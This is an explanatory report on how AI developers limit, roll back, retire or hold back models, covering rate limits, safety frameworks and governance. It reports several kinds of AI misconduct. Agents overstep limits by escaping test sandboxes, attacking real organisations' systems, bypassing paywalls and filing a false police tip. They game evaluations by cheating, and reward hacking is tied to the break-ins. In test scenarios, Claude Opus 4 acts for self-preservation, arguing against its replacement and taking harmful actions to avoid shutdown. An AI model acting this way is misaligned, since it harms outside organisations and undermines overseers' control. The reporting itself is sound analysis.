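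One critic of the service, Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers who lost an AI companion too abruptly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Her warning contradicts the usual assumption that switching a model off is the safe choice. It applies most strongly to the users whose attachment had made the service seem dangerous. It's a good argument for the gradual approach the company took, though nobody made a similar case for keeping Grok's replies going.

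### Agents that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. Developers routinely test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because they need to know what someone could do by misusing it. These tests are supposed to run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems. Developers often remove the model's usual safeguards first so that the test measures its full ability.

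On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. They did it to cheat on the evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later described two more incidents, both found by outside testing partners, in which its models had strayed onto the public internet. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

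OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been asked to find secret information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model put harmful software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it.

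The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, acknowledged in its written reasoning that the systems were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic found the trend from oldest to newest somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

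Anthropic's view of the incidents became harsher over the following weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had acted on bad information rather than because of bad dispositions. By the end of August it also blamed the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it reported that it had edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. That result seriously weakens the defence that false instructions had misled the model. So does a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet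 access.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That seems right for the most serious cases, but milder ones were soon found elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude running commands on a server it should not have used, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

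In one of these cases, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

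### What the companies restricted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). During the pause it built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

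By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training were running again, though some training tasks were still waiting for a manual review. Anthropic asked outside testers to check that the sandbox was sealed before every evaluation and to monitor each run live. It also asked them to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which stay clear even if a connection exists. If a tester instead writes "You do not have internet access" and that is false, a model that notices the connection may start to doubt what is real.

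Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further after the October cases and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already slowed or paused some training and some releases, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The incidents also prompted bills in Congress.

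No deployed model appears to have been pulled over any of these incidents. Anthropic's explanation is that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in the July cases. This is a reasonable defence of leaving Fable 5 in service, since the models in the tests ran without those safeguards. It doesn't justify leaving Mythos 5 in service, because that model runs without cybersecurity safeguards even in normal use. Mythos 5 had put harmful software on a public site, but customers whom Anthropic trusted continued to use it in much the same unprotected form, and at the end of August Anthropic was still preparing safety practices for them.

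### Why a disliked personality was reversed first

| Case | Who noticed first | Delay | What the company cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers before launch, then users | 3 days from first rollout to first fix | The new version |
| Grok | Users of X | 16 hours from update to shutdown | Public replies |
| Character.AI | People who sued, and lawmakers | 27 days from announcement to ban | Open-ended chat for under-18s |
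| Claude in cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, searching old records | About 3 months from first incident to pause | Evaluations and some training |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | The site's spam filter | 81 days from tip to notifying the police | Live web access in internal evaluations |

Most of the difference in speed came from how long it took to notice the problem. Once Anthropic saw suspicious records, it stopped its evaluations the same day, which was at least as fast as OpenAI's response to GPT-4o. But the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the evidence had been in its files since then. Millions of people were reading GPT-4o's answers and anyone on X could see Grok's, whereas a test run may have no human reader. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, using automated checks after the runs.

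The affected organisations were no better placed to raise the alarm. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In two cases, an ordinary automatic filter reacted first. The public software site's security system removed the harmful program, and the police site's spam filter caught the false tip, both before Anthropic knew that Claude was responsible.

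The people an agent harms are also usually not its users. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's personality can complain to the company or switch to another product. The company whose database Claude entered wasn't necessarily a customer, and it didn't know it had anything to complain about. Grok is a partial exception, because its posts offended many people who had never used it, but they could see which product was responsible.

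A rollback would have been a poor remedy for the agents. The older Opus 4.7 behaved worse than the newer research model, so restoring an earlier version might have brought back a more reckless one. The cause also seems to go beyond a single update. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the same model without the extra training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, though it can't establish that it did so in Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.

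If Anthropic is right, the agents and GPT-4o had a similar problem: in both cases, training rewarded a score that was easier to raise than the quality it was meant to measure. Fixing that takes much longer than restoring an earlier version. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its production training tasks for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating or broken instructions. It has managed a quick reversal only before release. In February, while training Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a copy from before this behavior began, losing three days of training.

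## When are models limited or retired for lack of capacity?

A model that works as intended can still be unavailable because its developer doesn't have enough chips to answer everyone at once. The developer can then slow service for everyone, reject some requests, charge more, or stop serving older models to free chips for newer ones.

### Why the chips run out

To generate each token, a chip has to read much of the language model's weights from memory. Doing that for a single user would leave most of the chip's computing power unused, so the serving software generates the next token for many conversations at once. Each conversation also needs memory for intermediate results, so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Once the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are loaded, a typical high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has less than 19 left for all its conversations.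 Adding conversations slows down everyone's answers, and once the memory is full, new conversations have to wait or go to another machine. Buying more machines takes months, and building a data centre for them takes longer.

Suppose a company's machines can produce one million tokens a second, enough to generate 20,000 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. Automated agents then request another 10,000 answers at the same time. If the company does nothing, each answer slows to about 33 tokens a second, and a 1,000-token answer takes 30 seconds. To keep the speed at 50 tokens a second, the company must make a third of the requests wait.

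A queue holds those 10,000 streams back until a place is free, but it produces no extra tokens. If every stream sends a new request as soon as it has its answer, an answer still takes 30 seconds on average, including ten seconds in the queue. The queue does let the company control the order, so it can serve people first and leave the agents until the evening, when fewer people are online.

A cap on use restricts agents most because, unlike people, they don't pause to read. If each agent may run for only half of every hour, about 5,000 are active at any moment, and the remaining 25,000 streams each get 40 tokens a second. To get back to 50, the company would have to block agents completely or start limiting people too.

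A higher price reduces demand. If doubling the price drives away half of the agents and a quarter of the other streams, the remaining 20,000 streams run at full speed. The company also earns twice as much per token, which helps pay for more chips. But a higher price favors users with more money, and a student who gives up may have had a better use for the model than a firm that stayed.

### How a rate limit works

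Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, tokens the customer sends and tokens the model writes, according to *Rate limits*, its guide for programmers who use its API. Each model has its own limits, which rise with the customer's tier. The tier depends largely on past use.

| Tier | Spending cap per month | Output tokens per minute, Fable 5.2 | Output tokens per minute, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
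| Start | $500 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |

Anthropic enforces the limits with a method called a token bucket. Each customer has an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each request subtracts the amount it uses. If the allowance is *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a second up to a maximum of *B*, then after *t* seconds without a request it is the smaller of *B* and *b* + *rt*.

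Take an invented limit of 120,000 input tokens a minute, which is a refill rate of 2,000 a second.

1. The bucket is full, and the customer sends a document of 90,000 tokens. The server accepts it, and 30,000 are left.
2. The customer immediately sends another document, of 50,000 tokens. The bucket is 20,000 short, so the server refuses the request with error 429 and a note to try again in ten seconds.
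3. Ten seconds later the bucket has regained 20,000 tokens, and the same request goes through.

If the counter reset at the start of each minute, thousands of customers could send their largest jobs in the same second. The bucket spreads these jobs out. A separate ramp limit restricts how fast a customer's use can grow. In any minute, a customer may exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount, so a sudden surge can fail even when it is within the ordinary limit. Anthropic describes all these figures as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums".

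Customers can avoid some of these limits by waiting or paying. Anthropic lets them submit up to 100,000 requests as a batch, which is processed from a queue and is exempt from the ramp limit. Customers who can't wait can use Anthropic's Priority Tier, which lets them reserve a number of tokens per minute in advance. Requests beyond that number are handled at the standard tier.

Monthly subscribers usually face a session cap, which covers a few hours, and a weekly cap. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant helps programmers write code with models from several developers, says its session cap prevents overload at busy times and its weekly cap controls the cost of agents that run for long periods or in parallel. Both caps count tokens and multiply them by a factor that depends on the model, so an expensive model uses up the allowance faster. A weekly cap is a crude way to handle a shortage that lasts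 a few hours a day, because it also stops people who work at night, when chips are idle.

### The limits of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it more than the company could handle. On 27 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the graphics processors that run the model. He announced temporary limits while OpenAI made the generator more efficient, and said free users would soon get three images a day (TechRadar, *‘Our GPUs are melting’*, 2025). He didn't specify the limit for paying users (Nolan, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*, 2025).

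Anthropic ran short of capacity because of demand from programmers. On 28 July 2025 it announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which would start a month later and add to the existing five-hour limit. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code day and night, and one had used "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan, according to the statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reported one cap for all models together and another for Claude Opus 4, with an estimated 40 to 80 hours of the cheaper Sonnet 4 per week. An agent running nonstop would use up those hours in about two to three days. Despite complaints, the limits were still in force in March 2026.

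In March 2026, Anthropic tried to move demand to quieter hours, initially with a reward. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the usage allowance for each five-hour period outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Before the promotion ended, subscribers noticed that their allowance was running out faster during those peak hours. After days of complaints, an Anthropic employee confirmed the change on X. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided, but only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan. According to AI Fix Hub's *Claude Throttling and Slow Responses During Peak Hours*, an anonymous troubleshooting guide and therefore a weak source, Anthropic partly lifted the restriction on 6 May.

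GitHub went further. On 20 April 2026 it paused sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans and tightened the caps for existing subscribers. It also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan and offered refunds to subscribers who wanted to leave. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups* quotes Joe Binder, the company's vice-president of product, as saying that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the plan's price. The problem is partly a shortage of chips and partly a pricing mistake, because a flat fee designed for people who type doesn't cover agents that work for hours.

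When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay for each use until Anthropic had enough capacity to put the model back in their plans, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The government's order took the model offline before 22 June.

OpenAI dropped a five-hour usage cap in the summer of 2026 and restored it in late August for Plus subscribers who used its Work and Codex tools. *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints on the blog The AI Downside, found that people objected less to the limits than to being unable to predict them.

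In November, OpenAI corrected a counting error, which had the same effect as lowering its usage limits. It had undercounted most users' consumption of its new GPT-6.2 models during launch week. After the correction, people reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). OpenAI didn't charge for the uncounted usage and reset subscribers' allowances once as an apology. It also merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber who then used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes and had no clear way to check how OpenAI had counted it.

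Subscribers who complained about these limits generally got an explanation, a refund or a reset. Only the peak-hour measure may have been eased within weeks, and the company had just found more chips, so it would have eased the measure even without complaints.

### The same limit as a safety measure

Rate limits also slow down misuse. Someone looking for a jailbreak may need thousands of attempts, and a cap makes these take longer, which gives the developer more time to notice. Limits do little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

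They are better suited to preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, because that takes a very large number of answers. Suppose a rival wants ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Fable 5, or ten billion tokens in all. Fable 5 has the same limits as Fable 5.2, so an account on the lowest tier could collect them in about ten weeks if it ran without a break. But at the launch price of $50 per million output tokens, the $500 monthly spending cap allows only ten million tokens a month, a thousandth of what the rival needs. The rival could still open a thousand accounts and finish in a month, so the effectiveness of per-account limits depends on how well the developer can spot accounts that belong together.

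Anthropic's guide opens by saying that the limits are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". Text that the servers have stored from an earlier request doesn't count towards the default input limits. This exemption makes sense as a way to save computing power, because stored text takes little work to process again, but it does nothing to stop an attacker. The guide attributes the lower starting limits for new customers to fraud and abuse, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5.2 has a quarter of Opus 5.5's allowance on the lowest tier. Fable may need more chips per answer, or Anthropic may want customers it doesn't know to have less access to its more powerful model, and both could be true. A programmer who hits a limit gets an error code that identifies the limit, but not why Anthropic set it at that level.

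*Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a forum copy of the email that announced the 2025 limits, lists account sharing and the resale of access alongside nonstop use, and says that all of these reduced capacity for other customers. At Google, safety checks themselves seem to have used up people's allowances. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported on 4 December 2026 that quotas on Google's AI Ultra plans had fallen by 40% after a reset three days earlier. It attributed the drop to a new cap, the removal of five-hour limits and safety checks that run in the background.

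A limit that eases at night or after a new data centre opens is probably caused by a shortage of chips, while one that applies only to certain topics or customers probably isn't. Outsiders can't check this if the developer hides the limit.

### Hidden limits on AI researchers

In June 2026, Anthropic weakened some of Claude's answers without telling the people who received them. The system card for Fable 5, a 319-page document on the model's safety, disclosed that the model would give less effective help to people building cutting-edge language models. This had nothing to do with a shortage of chips, and users could send as many requests as before. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

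*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage. The safeguards could rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal calculations or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. It added that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models.

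Lambert found the policy hard to distinguish from protecting a commercial lead. He accepted the visible restrictions on biology and hacking as consistent, and asked why AI research didn't get the same treatment. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

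Anthropic backed down within about two days. It said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with those on biology and hacking, and would give programmers a reason for the refusal. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called choosing the hidden one "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

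The argument about probing holds for rivals, but an honest researcher could also have received a weak answer, assumed it was the model's best, and had no reason to look for help elsewhere. The protest fixed that problem but left the restriction in place. It may have even widened the restriction slightly, since Anthropic warned that the visible version could block more harmless requests. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert credited the company with changing course quickly but thought the change had not fully restored trust.

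### Retirement as a permanent limit

Even a model that few people use needs machines kept ready with its weights loaded. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, says that the cost and complexity of serving models publicly grow roughly in proportion to their number, and gives this as the reason the company has to retire old ones. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a forum post about the announcement, asked how OpenAI then manages to offer around a hundred models in its API. The example suggests that a large company can afford to serve many models at once, though each still occupies chips that a newer model could use.

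OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers. Some had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. That warmth was closely related to the sycophancy that had forced a rollback four months earlier.

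On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, partly because of the earlier protest, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand, because users on the free plan couldn't choose the model. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would still be half a million people. Some users began to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

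This time OpenAI didn't back down. The 2025 protest had won paying users about six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over its successors. OpenAI removed one of those successors, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after it removed GPT-4o. Both remained available to programmers through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT therefore can't have freed all the machines that ran it. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

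To make retirement less final, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving them, and Anthropic called the promise a small, low-cost step. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

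Anthropic gave four reasons for making retirement gentler. Users lose a model they value, and researchers lose a subject of study. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down when the scenario left it no acceptable way to argue. Anthropic hopes a gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely, but it presented no experiment showing this.

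In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models, and Anthropic published a support page in response. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model remains available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to programmers on request, because many users and researchers were fond of it, although there had been no protest.

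The interview had a smaller effect. Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months. The company admits that an interview's setting can bias a model's answers, and the blog was Anthropic's idea, so the model's agreement is weak evidence of a lasting preference. Anthropic has not promised to keep any other retired model available.

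## Who inside a company decides to hold a model back?

Product staff can set a rate limit on their own, but a company's most senior people decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Since 2023, the leading developers have published rules for making that decision. The companies wrote these rules and can change them. Anthropic, for example, has already replaced its original promise to pause with a much more conditional one.

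### What the frameworks promise

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer picks the threats it takes most seriously, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each threat it sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities that would let a model make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. The company tests new models and promises that if one reaches a threshold, it will put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the gravest dangers, before developing it further. A halting condition applies when those safeguards aren't ready in time.

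Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to the latest version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. The counts don't measure how demanding the conditions are, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

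OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each threat. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole engineering process without human help. In that case, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It makes the same promise for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so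 it also controls when the halt can end.

As an exception, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, makes the more basic objection that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

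Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", as quoted by METR. Before wide release, a corporate governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Google's promise to stop is looser than OpenAI's. If its mitigations fall short, a pause is one of the responses it may choose. Google also warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

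### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It also promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. It set its warning thresholds below the capability level it considered dangerous, so that it could stop training in time, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

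A footnote in that first version stated that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The company later weakened the promise in two steps.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What happens if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards lag behind | Nothing changes, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
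| May 2025 | Pause training, or withdraw the model, if quicker interim measures don't reduce the risk enough | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| July 2026 | Delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing | No promise to delay |

The 2025 version was the most explicit about models already in use. If a model needed stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try a quick measure, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on one subject to a weaker model. If that failed, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary.

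The rewrite came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for more advanced models, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, relayed in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

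Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

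These conditions leave out the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but excluding this case also releases Anthropic from its promise when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without publishing a policy.

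A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include such automation. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the two promises to delay are now relevant. One depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, which will be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing leading models of their own. The other doesn't apply if even one rival has weak or secret safeguards.

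Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, consider version 3.0 the most significant update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy so far. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The charge that Anthropic broke its commitments is partly fair. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, but in 2023 it had said that other companies' risks would not excuse its own. The broader conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic built filters against biological and chemical weapons to comply with the old policy, and in May 2025 it switched on the stricter safeguards without being certain that its models required them.

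### Who signs off, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

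The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also appoints directors, oversee the two decision-makers. In 2025, the two had to tell both bodies about a decision to go ahead before acting on it. Now they have to tell them promptly after approving a Risk Report. But both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. This is the strongest check in the policy because it takes the decision away from management when commercial pressure is likely to distort it. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

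Staff have some influence too. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go straight to a board member.

OpenAI's main internal body is the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI emphasises that this person can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Management also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, was chair when the company put all its safety governance under the group.

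At OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee may demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI (2025) has said the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The directors have a legal reason to use that power. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, the company agreed that its directors would consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned on the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

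A board still relies on others to tell it when something is wrong. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news article, so it is weak evidence for the effect on oversight. Spreading the work might bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it also leaves no single team whose main job is to report problems.

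### Mythos Preview and the question of chips

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and chose to release it only to selected partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic believed the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would help attackers. The partners, which build or protect widely used software, were to use it to repair their own systems first.

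None of the policy's thresholds appears to have forced this decision. Of the four in the current version, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and one covers automated research. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations only as a subject for continuing assessment, and mentioned "phased deployments" as one possible response. Managers therefore used their discretion in Project Glasswing, which is to their credit, but they could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise.

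Sceptics suggested that Anthropic held the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. The circumstances partly support them. The company had tightened subscribers' peak-hour allowances only weeks earlier, and it was still short of capacity when it released Fable 5 in June. It would also get better publicity from calling the model too dangerous to release than from calling it too expensive to run.

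But a shortage of chips doesn't explain who got access. Anthropic could have rationed the model with a high price or a low usage cap and still let anyone buy access. In June it opened Fable 5 to everyone but kept its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for trusted defenders. Both models use about the same computing power to answer a question, so capacity can't explain why only one was public. This evidence about April is indirect, but it makes security a better explanation for the restriction than the shortage. The shortage may well have made the decision easier and reduced the number of partners.

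### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

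Both faults had become hard to overlook. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Under its framework, OpenAI can show that a model is safe by establishing that it consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out severe harm. A model that exceeds its authority undermines that argument. After the GPT-4o rollback, the company had also decided that deception alone could block a launch.

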